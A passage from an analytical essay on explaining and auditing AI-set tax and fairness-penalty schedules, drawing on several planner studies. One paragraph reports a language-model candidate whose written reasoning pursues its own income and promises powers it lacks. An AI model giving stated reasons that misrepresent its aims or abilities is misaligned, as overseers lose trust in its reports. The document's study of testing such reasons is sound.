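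A rerun can also show that the exact rate hardly matters. If rates of 25, 30 and 35 percent all score about the same, the explanation is that any rate in that range would do and the program happened to output 35. I expect many officials to find this disappointing, but it is useful to a legislature, which can choose 30 for its own reasons and still meet the objective almost as well.

Changing one rate at a time misses effects that depend on several rates together. For example, a high rate from 84 to 160 coins might work well only because the next bracket's rate is low. Testing every combination of changes to two brackets takes another 8,400 tables and still leaves out combinations of three or more.

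Analysts can use the same method on the choices behind the rates. In Trott and colleagues' pandemic simulation, the federal planner paid out an average of $35 billion in subsidies, compared with $630 billion under the real policies. The researchers then quadrupled the weight on health relative to the economy in the planner's objective and retrained it. Subsidies rose to $4.4 trillion. Comparing the two runs explains the size of the subsidies better than a close study of the planner could, because it shows how heavily that size depended on a weight people had chosen.

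Trott and colleagues also varied how strongly unemployment and infections respond to restrictions. The learned policies outperformed the real ones across most of the range, except when both responses were very different from the original estimates. A tax ministry could vary how much its simulated workers dislike effort, or how easily they find buyers for their goods, and publish the resulting rates. Critics could then dispute those assumptions, as they do with Saez's elasticity.

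### Fit a simple model to the planner

Rerunning the simulation explains a rate by its effects. If the planner will set new rates every year, taxpayers also need to know what it responds to. An analyst can record the planner's inputs and rates over thousands of simulated years, then fit a simple model, such as a weighted sum or a short decision tree, that predicts the rates from the inputs.

The simple model might show that the tax rate on middle incomes rises by five points whenever wood costs more than six coins. A taxpayer could use that rule to guess next year's rate, but it would not explain why expensive wood should mean higher taxes. The rule also describes an imitation of the planner, which will sometimes be wrong. If the imitation matches the planner in 90 percent of years, the rates in the other 10 percent have no explanation, and those years might include the recession a committee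 most wants to ask about.

Trott and colleagues didn't need the imitation because people can read their log-linear rules directly. The rule for US states sets one of ten levels of restriction, and each level is more likely when its weighted sum of inputs is higher. Most of the weights made sense. For example, they made tighter restrictions more likely as infections rose.

The weights also showed that the rule shifted strongly towards looser restrictions simply because time had passed. Trott and colleagues point out that the date may mean less than health or economic data, and that a practitioner might want to make the rule depend on the date less or not at all. A tax planner could easily learn to do something similar, such as cutting a rate because it is year eight of a ten-year simulation, and a table of average rates would not reveal this.

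Weights can be hard to interpret even when they are visible. Vaccinations also rose as the pandemic went on, and when two inputs move together, training can put the weight on either of them with nearly the same results. The large weight on time might therefore partly reflect vaccinations, a more sensible input. To find out, the researchers would have to remove time from the inputs, retrain and compare the results.

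### Look inside the network

Researchers can also study the planner's neural network directly and trace how each input raises or lowers a rate. For the AI Economist, some evidence suggests that this would explain very little.

In *Large Legislative Models*, Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024) trained the AI Economist's planner with all of its inputs replaced by a row of ones, so it had no information about what the workers owned or what was happening in the market. It performed as well as the ordinary planner. They conclude that the best tax rates in this economy can be fixed, and that training a whole network to produce them makes the problem harder than necessary.

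If they are right, a researcher could spend months tracing how the network turns the price of stone into a tax rate, and end up with an accurate account of something that makes no difference to welfare. But the test used only three training runs. It also doesn't show that the ordinary planner ignores its inputs, since a planner might react to them without doing any better. And if the blinded planner kept its memory, it could still have changed its rates from year to year. Still, the result suggests that a ministry should try a fixed table of rates before it tries to explain a changing one.

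Gasztowtt and colleagues also tested a much simpler learner called a bandit. It keeps an average score for every option, usually picks the best one so far, and occasionally tries another at random. They compared the two methods in three small games:

| Game | AI Economist | Bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Harvesting apples without exhausting the trees | 44.7 | 44.0 |
| Harvesting apples while keeping a river clean | 43.9 | 38.2 |
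| Cooperating to open a door | 23.5 | 24.0 |

The AI Economist clearly performed better than the bandit in the river game, and they performed similarly in the other two games. In the first game, where the planner sets three tax rates, the bandit needed about 40 percent fewer steps.

A bandit appeals to an official because it produces a list of every option with its average score. Such a list isn't practical for 1.8 billion tables, but a ministry willing to use three brackets, with rates in steps of ten points, would have only 1,331. It could test all of them and publish the results, so that anyone could look up how their preferred rates had done.

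### Planners that write down their reasons

Unlike an ordinary planner, a language model can write a reason next to each rate. Karten and colleagues see this as a major advantage of their LLM Economist. They argue that earlier reinforcement learning systems obscured the links between people's preferences, policies and outcomes, whereas theirs exposes the agents' reasoning.

The planner did well in the researchers' simulation, but Saez schedules did better in two settings. With seven brackets, the planner's schedule raised welfare by 93 percent over the US federal rates, while the variation that the researchers found by searching around it, which they treat as the Saez benchmark, raised welfare by 114 percent. With three brackets and fully rational workers, a Saez schedule also did better. The abstract nevertheless describes the planner's results as an improvement on Saez solutions. But both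 Saez schedules started from the planner's solution, and the researchers say they could not have found them otherwise.

The workers in the comparison behind the 93 percent figure were language models playing characters such as a teacher or an entrepreneur. A worker dissatisfied with the tax lost a large amount of utility, enough to halve it if the rates were off by one bracket. Some of the gain may therefore come from satisfying the opinions about tax that the researchers had written into the characters' descriptions.

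In the experiment where candidates compete for votes to become the planner, one candidate proposes in its written reasoning a rate of 18 percent on incomes from $47,000 to $160,000, with two extra percentage points above $1 million to help pay for it. The candidate expects company founders to support this and teachers not to object. It adds that the plan keeps the candidate's own "reinvestment margin high while sounding fair to the median voter".

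A committee would find that reasoning much easier to question than a row of numbers, but it has two problems as an explanation of the rates. The candidate says it aims to win votes and protect its own income, whereas the planner's objective is everyone's welfare. The candidate also promises a larger rebate for research and a change to a payroll tax credit, neither of which exists in the simulation that Karten and colleagues describe. The planner sets marginal rates, and the revenue goes back to everyone in equal shares. At least part of the reasoning is therefore about a policy the candidate had no power to carry out.

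Other language-model planners give no reasons for their rates. In *TaxAgent*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) simulated 50 households over 120 months. Their prompt gives the planner each household's income and wealth, the past tax rates, and recent figures for equality and productivity. The planner must return only seven rates, and the prompt ends with the instruction "Keep the thinking process to yourself."

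Over the last 40 months, this planner scored higher on equality times productivity than the Saez tax, the US federal rates or no tax. Inflation was about 8 percent, higher than under the Saez tax. Wang and colleagues credit the planner's success to its emphasis on equality and its flexibility. This is their interpretation of graphs of the results, and why the planner set the rates it did remains unknown.

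An example in their appendix shows how little the numbers reveal. The planner began with the US rates and then changed them:

| Bracket | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rates | 10% | 12% | 22% | 24% | 32% | 35% | 37% |
| New rates | 10% | 15% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 40% | 45% |

The new rates are all multiples of five and look like a slightly more progressive version of the old ones that a person might have jotted down. The model may have worked them out from the household data, or it may have produced a typical-looking tax table based on the many in its training data. A reviewer cannot use the objective to explain the rates either, because the prompt only asks for rates that will build the society the model considers best.

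### Test whether a written reason drives the rate

Karten and colleagues do not report testing whether the planner's written reasons affect its rates, but some of their other experiments show how one could. They removed from its prompt either the instruction to explore new rates or the instruction to settle on rates that had worked. The planner reached 84.9 percent of the best achievable welfare with both instructions, 77.9 percent without the first, and 63.0 percent without the second. Both instructions clearly had a large influence on its choices, but neither would appear in a speech about founders and teachers.

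Gasztowtt and colleagues ran a similar test on their language-model planners. They removed the description of the game from the prompt, so the model was choosing numbers to maximise an unknown score. Results became significantly worse in all three games, so the models had evidently been using general knowledge about how people behave as well as the record of past scores.

In the river game, players would rather pick apples than clean the river, so the planner has to pay them to clean. The AI Economist settled on a payment of about 2.75, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash settled on about 2.0 and finished with a lower score. Gemini's written responses suggest why it paid less, since they expressed reluctance to choose extreme values, especially when the benefit was indirect. A tax planner with the same tendency would produce moderate rates that are easy to defend in public, but it might miss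 better ones.

A reviewer can test a stated reason by changing the facts it refers to. Suppose the planner's stated reason for cutting the middle rate is that middle incomes had fallen. The reviewer can give the planner the same record, edited so that middle incomes didn't fall. If the planner still makes the same cut, the fall in incomes probably didn't cause it. The reviewer can also delete the written reasoning, or replace it with an argument for the opposite policy, and see whether the rate changes. The reviewer needs to run each version many times because language models' answers are usually partly random.

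A reason that fails this test could still be a good argument for the rate. If reruns of the simulation show that a lower middle rate helps when middle incomes fall, a minister can honestly make that case, but shouldn't claim that this is why the program set the rate there.

Some recent work judges a planner more by what its policies do than by what it writes. In *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (2026), a language model chooses a policy within set limits, and a standard type of macroeconomic model calculates the consequences. The final criterion is whether the policy improves clearly reported outcomes under stated assumptions, however convincing it sounds. The experiments also test whether the planner uses the direction of the economic language it receives.

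Mi and colleagues built a system that tests tax policies in a simulation before choosing one. A reviewer could ask for the list of rejected policies and the predicted result of each. If the predictions are good, that list would come fairly close to the table of gains and losses that Saez's formula provides. The simulation's one-year forecasts of output, consumption and capital for 2024 were within 0.8 percent of the real figures. Its predictions of changes in individuals' working hours were less accurate, which is a drawback here because working more or less is one of the main ways people respond to an income tax.

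## Examine the penalty attached to each bracket

Income tax brackets sort people by income, and being taxed at a high rate does not imply wrongdoing. The fairness tax sorts firms by how equally they serve different groups of consumers, so a firm with a low score pays more because of its conduct. Before accepting such a table, a reviewer should check whether the firm could have acted differently and whether consumers would have been better off if it had.

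Thibodeau, Nekoei and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Incentives in Response to Unfair Dynamic Pricing*, trained a planner to set a tax of this kind. They were concerned with dynamic pricing, in which a firm uses consumer data to find the most profitable price. That price can shut out a whole group, which matters much more for health insurance or housing than for concert tickets.

### One price for two groups

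The simulated market has four firms, A to D, which sell one product each and do not compete. Each firm charges a single price to two groups of consumers, and high prices put off group 1 more easily. At price p, the probability that a member of group i buys is

Pᵢ(p) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(bᵢ + wᵢ × p)))

where bᵢ reflects how much the group wants the product, and wᵢ, a negative number, how fast its demand falls as the price rises. The fairness score is

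f = 1 − |P₁(p) − P₂(p)|

The published values of b and w for firm A are a good reason to intervene. The firm earns most at a price of about 5.50, where 94 percent of group 2 buy the product but only 2 percent of group 1 do. Its score at that price is 0.08. At a price of 2.45, 85 percent of group 1 and nearly all of group 2 would buy, and the firm's profit per consumer would fall by only 14 percent, from 2.63 to 2.27. Few firms would accept that loss voluntarily, but a tax could make the lower price more profitable after tax.

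The planner divides the range of fairness scores into five brackets and sets a tax rate for each, which applies to all of a firm's profit. In the next period, it returns the revenue to consumers as a subsidy that lowers the effective price, and it chooses each group's share. It tries to maximize the average across firms of after-tax profit times fairness score.

Thibodeau and colleagues trained three planners. The first sets a fixed schedule. The second sets a schedule using each firm's current fairness score and profit. The third, the full reinforcement learning version, uses the same data and can change its rates every period. The table compares them with untaxed firms and with "fairness-aware" firms, which pay no tax and voluntarily maximise profit times fairness.

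| | Fairness score | Profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untaxed firms | 0.41 | 2.77 | 1.21 |
| Fairness-aware firms | 0.76 | 2.40 | 1.82 |
| Fixed schedule | 0.72 | 2.25 | 1.64 |
| Schedule set from firms' data | 0.80 | 2.23 | 1.78 |
| Schedule that can change every period | 0.79 | 2.51 | 2.06 |

All three planners gave about two thirds of the subsidy to group 1.

### How good the results are

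In the study's headline result, the full version achieved 13.19 percent more welfare than the fairness-aware firms. An official who receives a single table should look instead at the result for the fixed schedule, which improved on untaxed firms by about 35 percent but fell about 10 percent short of the fairness-aware ones.

The 13.19 percent lead also depends on a benchmark that is too low. The comparison uses a welfare of 0.77 for firm B, but the fairness score and profit reported for that firm multiply to 0.97. Correcting this cuts the lead to about 10 percent. Firm B's demand curves also imply that it could reach a welfare of 1.58 at a price near 2.10. Using that figure cuts the lead to about 2 percent, a difference much smaller than the standard error of 0.15 on the planner's result.

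The subsidy also explains part of the planner's success. Consumers with a subsidy can pay more, which is probably how firm D made a profit of 3.43 when the most it could earn in the untaxed market was 3.34. The fairness-aware firms had no subsidy to help them. When Thibodeau and colleagues ran the planners without a subsidy, the fixed schedule's welfare averaged 1.07 across the four firms (the study's summary column has 0.86), which is worse than leaving the firms alone. They caution that this comparison is difficult because without a subsidy the tax revenue disappears from the simulated economy.

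Even with the subsidy, Firm C's welfare was only 1.15 under the full version, compared with 1.49 when untaxed. Thibodeau and colleagues attribute this to the shape of its demand curves and to its "fairer" price being higher than its most profitable one.

### What the researchers concede

Thibodeau and colleagues describe their schedules as "seemingly interpretable" but doubt that decision-makers or the public would easily accept them. They expect the brackets in particular to be hard to accept, "especially since they are linked with a penalty". In a master's thesis of the same title, Thibodeau (2024) adds that policies based only on learning algorithms can be hard to justify to the public.

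They do not explain why a penalty makes acceptance harder, but the reason may be that people expect more explanation for a penalty than for a rate. A taxpayer who asks why the income tax rate is 35 percent wants a reason for the number. A firm that pays a penalty also wants to know what it did wrong and what it should do next year, and "The program scored this rate highest" doesn't answer either question.

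The same part of the study lists several other problems:

- Fairer firms faced lower rates in every training run, but the rates themselves varied from run to run. Thibodeau and colleagues had also changed how the program stores its training examples, so that it would not forget the brackets it rarely saw.
- Somebody could feed the planner false data, a tactic known as poisoning. Firms would have an obvious motive.
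- Firms increasingly set prices by algorithm, and nobody knows how those algorithms would adapt to the tax.
- The simulated consumers cannot switch to a competitor. With competition, the gains might be harder to achieve.
- It is hard to see how a real government would measure each firm's fairness.

These concessions are serious and count in the study's favour. Thibodeau and colleagues present the framework as a guide for future research and don't claim it is ready for use.

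### The formula for the tax

Thibodeau, Nekoei and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets*, moved on to markets in which firms compete, and wrote the tax out more precisely. With B brackets of equal width, a firm with fairness score f is in bracket b if

(b − 1)/B ≤ f < b/B

and after tax it keeps

profit × (1 − τ_b)

where τ_b is the bracket's rate. The 2024 tax has the same form, with B equal to 5. Read literally, the formula has no bracket for a firm with a perfect score of 1, so a statute would need to add it to the top one.

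The 2025 paper also supplies a simple hand-drawn table, the prior schedule, with rates of

τ_b = 1 − b/B

With ten brackets, a firm pays 90 percent in the lowest bracket, 80 percent in the next, and nothing in the top one. The tests below use this schedule because its arithmetic is easy to check. A learned schedule has different rates but the same structure.

The planner's objective in the 2025 paper is

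W = (average after-tax profit) × (market fairness)

where market fairness is one minus the largest gap between groups in the share of people who buy from no firm at all. Tax revenue does not appear in this objective. If the average profit is 100 and market fairness is 0.9, W is 90 with no tax and 81 with a tax of 10 percent, as though the government had burned the money. The planner therefore does best with the lowest rates that still keep firms in the fairer brackets.

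When the 2024 study counted profit before tax instead, the planner taxed firms at very high rates. The size of the penalty therefore depended heavily on how the researchers treated revenue. A minister defending a 60 percent rate could say that it deters unfair pricing, but not that the firm had done 60 percent worth of harm, because the objective does not measure harm that way.

### Jumps at the boundaries

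Under the prior schedule with ten brackets, a firm that earns 100 pays 30 if its fairness score is 0.69 and 20 if its score is 0.71. At 0.69, the firm would accept a profit as low as 87.50 to cross the boundary, since it would then keep 80 percent of 87.50, which is the same 70 it keeps now. It would therefore give up as much as 12.5 percent of its profit to raise its score by 0.02.

A firm in bracket b of the prior schedule would give up to 1/(b + 1) of its profit to reach the next bracket. This maximum is half its profit at the lowest boundary and a tenth at the highest, so the schedule gives the least fair firms the strongest incentive to become fairer, which seems sensible.

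Within a bracket, the tax gives a firm no incentive to change its price, because it takes the same share of profit at every price that keeps the firm there. A firm that improves from 0.61 to 0.69, for example, still pays 30 percent. The tax can only affect prices if firms expect a new price to move them into a different bracket. The step-by-step listing in the 2025 paper assigns firms to brackets before they choose their prices, so a firm that treated its rate as fixed would have no tax incentive to change its price.

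Jumps also make small measurement errors expensive. Suppose that 60 percent of one group and 31 percent of another buy from a firm, so its true score is 0.71. A regulator who surveys 1,000 people from each group would put the score below 0.70 about a third of the time by chance. The firm would then pay 30 instead of 20 for the same conduct.

A profit tax has to vary with the fairness score to change firms' prices, but it can do so without jumps between brackets. A government could set the rate at one minus the score, so that a firm with a profit of 100 would pay 31 at a score of 0.69 and 29 at 0.71. The firm would keep its profit multiplied by its score, which is exactly what the fairness-aware firms used as the benchmark in the 2024 study maximise. Brackets do give pricing teams a clear target, such as a score of 0.70, but a ministry that prefers learned brackets should show what else they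 add to this simpler rule.

### Blame for what a rival does

In the 2025 market, consumers choose between the firms and buying nothing. A member of group i gets utility from firm j of

U_ij = α_j − β_i × p_ij

where α_j is the product's appeal, β_i is the group's sensitivity to price, and p_ij is the price that the firm charges that group. The probability of choosing firm j is

exp(U_ij) / (sum of exp(U) over all the options, including buying nothing)

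Because every option is in the sum, one firm's sales depend on everyone else's prices. Suppose that there are two firms, that each gives both groups a utility of 1, and that buying nothing gives 0. Each firm sells to 42 percent of each group and has a perfect score. The rival then cuts its price for group 1, which raises that group's utility from the rival to 2:

| Group 1's choices | Before the cut | After the cut |
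|---|---|---|
| Buys from the firm | 42% | 24% |
| Buys from the rival | 42% | 67% |
| Buys nothing | 16% | 9% |

The firm still sells to 42 percent of group 2, so its score falls from 1 to 0.82 although it has changed nothing. Under the prior schedule with ten brackets, its rate rises from zero to 10 percent. The rival's score falls to 0.76, and it pays 20 percent. If group 1 is the poorer group, both firms are taxed because the rival did what the tax is meant to encourage.

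The tax does give the firm a useful incentive to match the rival's price cut. If the firm does so, its score recovers to 0.95, its tax rate returns to zero, and the share of group 1 who buy nothing falls to 6 percent. A government could also argue that the tax doesn't require blame, just as a pollution tax applies to a factory whatever its owner's motives. That position is reasonable, but a government that takes it should stop describing the charge as a response to unfair behaviour.

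The schedule can penalize specialist firms even when the market as a whole is fair. Suppose one insurer sells to 60 percent of younger people and 20 percent of older people, and another does the reverse. Everyone has the same 20 percent chance of being uninsured, so the market is perfectly fair by the planner's measure. Yet each insurer scores 0.60 and pays a 30 percent penalty. Thibodeau and colleagues give a similar example to show that a fair market can contain unfair firms, but they don't discuss whether those firms deserve a penalty.

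Differences in cost can also produce a gap in premiums. In the 2025 insurance market, covering a low-income customer costs one insurer 3.50, compared with 2.50 for a high-income customer. If the insurer adds the same margin to both, it will charge the poorer customer more. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Designing Fairness in Insurance Pricing* notes a related difficulty with making premiums independent of group membership, because risks differ between groups and insurers have very different mixes of customers. A legislature may still want insurers to close the gap, because people need health cover whatever it costs to provide. If so, it should state openly that it is asking insurers or their other customers to bear part of the cost.

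Finally, the law may already forbid the remedy for a gap in purchases between groups. The tax's idea of fairness, called demand fairness, comes from *Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints* (Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei, 2022). The paper shows that, under common models of demand, a seller generally can't equalise both prices and purchases between groups that value the product differently. New York banned price differences based on gender in 2020. If men and women differ in what they will pay, a firm that obeys the ban may have a gap in purchases that it can't close by offering one sex a discount.

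Other measures of fairness also conflict. In French motor insurance data, *Welfare implications of fair and accountable insurance pricing* (2026) found that equalising prices between men and women widened the gap in markups, the amount charged above cost. A firm could therefore score well on one measure by doing worse on another, and the choice of measure determines who pays the penalty.

### Closing the gap by selling less

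A firm can raise its fairness score by selling more to the group it serves badly or less to the group it serves well. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term "levelling down" for making the better-off group worse off purely to reduce a gap, and points out that this does not directly benefit the other group.

The 2024 demand curves show that the tax can cause both kinds of change. Leaving the subsidy aside, the table shows the most profitable prices for firms A and C without a tax, and then under the prior schedule with five brackets:

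| | A, untaxed | A, taxed | C, untaxed | C, taxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 5.50 | 2.64 | 5.65 | 6.80 |
| Group 1 who buy | 2% | 80% | 27% | 20% |
| Group 2 who buy | 94% | nearly 100% | 75% | 60% |
| Fairness score | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Tax rate at that score | 80% | 0% | 40% | 20% |

Firm A halves its price and opens its market to group 1, which is an excellent result for a tax. Firm C raises its price and loses customers in both groups, but its tax rate is still halved because group 2 drops out faster than group 1.

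The objective also favours this. At the price of about 7.40 that the study calculates for a fairness-aware firm C, 17 percent of group 1 and 51 percent of group 2 buy, yet welfare rises from 1.49 to 1.66. Firm B's reported benchmark score and profit match a price of about 8, at which almost nobody in group 1 buys and group 2's share drops from 77 to 41 percent. Thibodeau and colleagues acknowledge that some of their fair prices exceed the profit-maximising ones, and call these benchmarks counter-intuitive. In their 2025 credit market, the share of people who took no loan rose from 17.3 to 21.8 percent under the learned tax, even though the market became fairer.

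Firms that can charge each group a different price have a better option. Cohen and colleagues show that, when demand falls linearly with price, a seller under demand fairness cuts the price for the group that buys less and raises it for the other. Profit, consumer surplus (what buyers would have paid minus what they did pay) and total welfare all fall. They also found that welfare fell in computations with S-shaped demand curves like those in the 2024 study.

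This sounds like a decisive objection to the tax, but one of their own examples makes it look weaker. About a third of consumers value the product at no more than 1, and the rest at up to 4.50. Equalising purchases completely would have these effects:

- The price for the first group falls from 0.80 to 0.59, and the share who buy rises from 20 to 41 percent.
- The price for the second group rises from 2.55 to 2.66, and the share who buy falls from 43 to 41 percent.

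Total welfare falls by only 3 percent, while access for the first group doubles. Welfare here is measured in money, so it gives more weight to people who are willing to pay more, often because they are richer. Cohen and colleagues suggest demand fairness for education and health care, where equal access may matter more than total welfare. A legislator could reasonably accept that trade-off, but it is hard to think of anyone who would want firm C's.

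One way to tell the two apart is to score the worst-served group instead of the gap. *Learning Fair Demand Models* (Elmachtoub, Kim and Tan, 2026) compares rules that narrow gaps with "Rawlsian" rules, which protect whoever is worst off. A Rawlsian rule might require at least a certain share of every group to buy. On that measure, firm A still improves, from 2 to 80 percent, but firm C falls from 27 to 20 percent and would earn no reward. The paper also shows that such a rule can raise profit if the firm had overestimated what a group would pay, because it moves the price closer to the one the firm should have charged.

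The Rawlsian measure also has drawbacks. A firm could meet a 50 percent floor by serving half of one group and 95 percent of the other, which many people would still call unfair. In a market with ten competitors, hardly any firm could sell to half of either group. A simpler safeguard is to keep the fairness score but refuse a lower rate to any firm whose sales to the worst-served group have fallen. This would deny firm C the lower rate, but it might also deny it to a firm that had lost those customers to a cheaper rival.

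### From fair firms to a fair market

People need only one insurer, so the most important gap is the difference between groups in the share of people who buy from no one. A regulator cannot tax a whole market for that gap, so Thibodeau and colleagues use a theorem in the 2025 paper to justify taxing individual firms. If each of n firms has a gap of at most ε, the gap in the share who buy nothing is at most n × ε, and never more than 1.

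The share of a group who buy nothing is 1 minus the shares who buy from each firm. The difference between two groups in that share is therefore minus the sum of their differences at each firm. Each of these n differences is at most ε in size, so their sum is at most n × ε in size.

If three firms each have a gap of 0.1, the market gap can't exceed 0.3, but with ten such firms it can reach 1, the maximum for any market. This happens when each firm sells to a different 10 percent of group 1 and to nobody in group 2, so that everyone in group 1 has the product and nobody in group 2 does. Each firm still has a gap of only 0.1 and a score of 0.9, which puts it in the top bracket of the prior schedule, where the tax rate is zero.

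The score's weakness is that it compares shares of the whole population, so a small firm always has a small gap, however selective it is. A large firm that sells to 50 percent of one group and 35 percent of the other scores 0.85 and pays 10 percent. A law would at least have to count affiliated companies as one firm, or a large seller could improve its score by splitting up.

The 2025 paper's results include one market where the limit is useful and one where it is not. When Thibodeau and colleagues trained a planner purely to maximise fairness, each of two insurers had a gap of 0.053. The theorem limits the market gap to twice that, 0.106, and the actual gap was 0.105. In the credit market, the largest gap among five lenders was 0.237. Five times that is more than 1, so the theorem provides no useful limit, although the actual market gap was 0.209.

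An appendix gives a version of the theorem that holds with high probability instead of certainty. For ten firms with gaps of at most 0.1, its limit is about 0.86 at 95 percent confidence, which is a weak guarantee. This version also assumes that the firms' gaps are independent, although the firms compete for the same customers. The inequality behind it limits how far a total strays from its average, so the result holds only if the gaps cancel out on average. The gaps don't cancel out if most firms neglect the same group, which is the situation the tax exists to prevent.

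The theorem still supports the tax in concentrated markets. With two or three large firms, pushing each one towards a small gap guarantees a fairly small gap overall, even without an agreement between them. In a market with dozens of sellers, the regulator should measure the market gap directly and check whether it falls.

### The data a regulator would need

To calculate a fairness score, a regulator needs to know which group each customer belongs to. It also needs to know how many people in each group could have bought from the firm but did not, which the firm's sales records will not include. Thibodeau and colleagues expect that a government would need consumer-level data from each firm as well as data on the wider market.

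Many firms may not have the group labels. FPF's *The Price is Right* (2026) reports that retailers set prices using a broad range of non-personal data. A shop that changes its prices with the time of day, for example, does not need to know a customer's income or ethnicity. To apply the tax, the government might have to make firms collect sensitive information they have not needed before.

The regulator could guess instead, for example by inferring income from a postcode. If the groups are the same size and the guess is wrong for one person in five, the firm that sells to 60 percent of one group and 31 percent of the other will appear to sell to about 54 and 37 percent. Its score rises from 0.71 to 0.83, and its tax rate falls from 20 to 10 percent. Because wrong guesses make unfair firms look fairer, those firms have little reason to help correct these errors.

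Better statistics can help somewhat. Elmachtoub and colleagues cite work on calculating the range in which a gap must lie when nobody has recorded group membership. UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework* reports that insurers increasingly have to prove that their pricing algorithms don't disadvantage particular groups. Some of the data collection may therefore happen even without a fairness tax. The article also describes research that found standard tests can hide discrimination in insurance pricing, which is a reason to collect better data even if no tax ever depends on it.

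An investigator deciding which firm to look at next can often work with a range, but a tax bill needs one number. If the evidence shows only that a firm's score is between 0.62 and 0.78, the prior schedule gives a rate of either 30 or 20 percent, and the law would have to state which rate the firm pays.

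## Check which rates the training supports

A planner learns about a rate from what happens when taxpayers face it. It may have tried one rate in a schedule on thousands of taxpayers and another on almost none, and the schedule doesn't show the difference. A reviewer therefore needs to know how many taxpayers faced each rate during training. This matters most for the highest penalties, because few firms pay them when a tax works.

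### Why the planner knows little about empty brackets

Under a whole-base tax, only firms in a bracket pay its rate. If every firm stays out of the bracket, small changes in the rate don't affect the planner's score, so training provides no information about what the rate should be. Under a marginal tax, people with incomes above a bracket also pay its rate, so training still provides information about a middle bracket even if nobody's income ends there.

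The fairness tax empties some of its own brackets. This table places the four firms of the 2024 study by their average scores:

| Fairness score | Untaxed | Fixed schedule | Schedule that can change every period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | A | none | none |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | B | none | none |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | C | C | C |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | D | A, B | B |
| 0.8 to 1 | none | D | A, D |

Once the tax is working, on average no firms are in the two lowest brackets, which carry the heaviest penalties. Firms may still have entered those brackets in individual runs.

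The 2025 study uses 20 brackets for markets with two insurers or five lenders, so at least 18 or 15 brackets, respectively, are empty at any moment. Thibodeau and colleagues write that the prior schedule kept the learned one interpretable in brackets "with few or no training examples". The rates there look sensible mainly because a person drew them. In the insurance market, the learned and hand-drawn schedules produced the same market fairness, 0.895. Welfare was 10 percent higher under the learned schedule because firms kept more profit, which the researchers attribute to lower taxes in the brackets that firms had reached. With two insurers, that gain seems to come from at most two of the 20 rates.

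The AI Economist's top bracket is a milder case, with 92 percent fewer incomes than under the other taxes. Each update of the planner used 6,000 simulated steps, or 60 tax years, which gives 240 incomes in the four-worker economy. If 5 percent of incomes were in the top bracket under another tax (a made-up figure), 92 percent fewer would leave about one per update. A billion steps of training would still include many thousands of top-bracket incomes, so the planner does get some training on the top rate. But each update has little information about that rate, and it is mixed with the effects of six other rates.

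### What FairReplayBuffer fixes

The planner in the 2024 study learns from a replay buffer, a store of past examples that each record the firms' scores and profits, the rates the planner set, and the reward that followed. The program repeatedly draws a random batch from the buffer and adjusts the planner's network to fit it. An ordinary buffer discards its oldest examples first, so as firms become fairer, the examples of very unfair firms eventually drop out and few new ones replace them. Thibodeau and colleagues found that their planner had difficulty retaining meaningful information about the lower brackets.

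They replaced the ordinary buffer with one they named FairReplayBuffer, which works like this:

1. When an example arrives, the program works out a fairness bracket from the firms' data and adds the example to that bracket's list.
2. To build a batch, the program divides the batch size by the number of brackets.
3. It draws that many examples from each list, shuffles them and trains on the result.

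Suppose the store holds 100,000 examples, and 1,000 of them come from the lowest of five brackets. An ordinary batch of 250 would include two or three of these on average, while FairReplayBuffer would include 50. The planner keeps training on unfair firms after they become rare, so it is less likely to forget what it learned about them.

The method can't supply experience that the planner never had. Drawing the same 1,000 examples 20 times as often doesn't provide as much information as 20,000 different examples, and the method can't draw anything from an empty list. Old examples can also become outdated because the simulation shifts the firms' demand curves every 50,000 steps.

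The published procedure also does not specify how the program chooses a bracket for each example. Each example covers four firms, which may be in four different brackets, but the program files it under only one. An example in the lowest bracket's list could therefore be mostly about firms in other brackets. A reviewer should ask to see the code for this step.

Thibodeau and colleagues say they designed the buffer to produce a schedule "with intuitive patterns". That is a reasonable aim, but if they chose the training method partly because it gave a sensible-looking table, the table's sensible look is not independent evidence that the rates are right.

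### A penalty that nobody pays

Some rates would remain undetermined even with unlimited experience. For example, suppose a single firm can choose between two prices. At one price it earns 100 and has a fairness score of 0.65. At the other it earns 90 and has a score of 0.85, which puts it in a zero-rate bracket. Welfare is the firm's after-tax earnings multiplied by its score, as in the 2024 study's objective.

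If the rate on the lower bracket is τ, the firm keeps 100 × (1 − τ) at the less fair price and 90 at the fairer one. It switches as soon as τ exceeds 10 percent:

| Rate on the lower bracket | Firm's score | Firm keeps | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.65 | 100 | 65.0 |
| 5% | 0.65 | 95 | 61.8 |
| 9% | 0.65 | 91 | 59.2 |
| 11% | 0.85 | 90 | 76.5 |
| 40% | 0.85 | 90 | 76.5 |
| 100% | 0.85 | 90 | 76.5 |

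A planner that tried every rate a million times would learn only that the rate should be above 10 percent. The ministry can use the objective to justify having a penalty and its minimum size, but not to justify choosing 60 percent over 15, because both score 76.5 and nobody pays the penalty at either rate.

The table also shows why training might miss the solution. Each increase in the rate between 0 and 10 percent lowers welfare, so a planner that started near zero and moved in small steps could settle on a rate of zero.

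Training still has to output some number. Suppose that separate runs end anywhere from 10 to 100 percent with equal probability. The average of 20 runs would then fall within 6 points of 55 percent about two times in three. On a graph, that would look like a fairly precise finding. The 2024 study's graph of tax rates shows averages over 20 runs. An undetermined penalty could explain why the rates varied between those runs while the overall pattern held, but so could noise in training.

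### When firms make mistakes or differ

The example assumes a single firm that knows its profit at both prices and always picks the price that leaves it more after tax. It also assumes that the regulator measures the score exactly and that nobody objects to a harsh penalty as long as no one pays it. Relaxing these assumptions can give the rate a definite value, but the value depends heavily on how one relaxes them.

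If the firm sets the wrong price in one period out of 20 regardless of the tax rate, it pays the tax in that period, and a higher rate only takes more of its profit. Welfare is then 75.6 at a rate of 11 percent and 72.7 at 100 percent, so the lowest effective rate is best.

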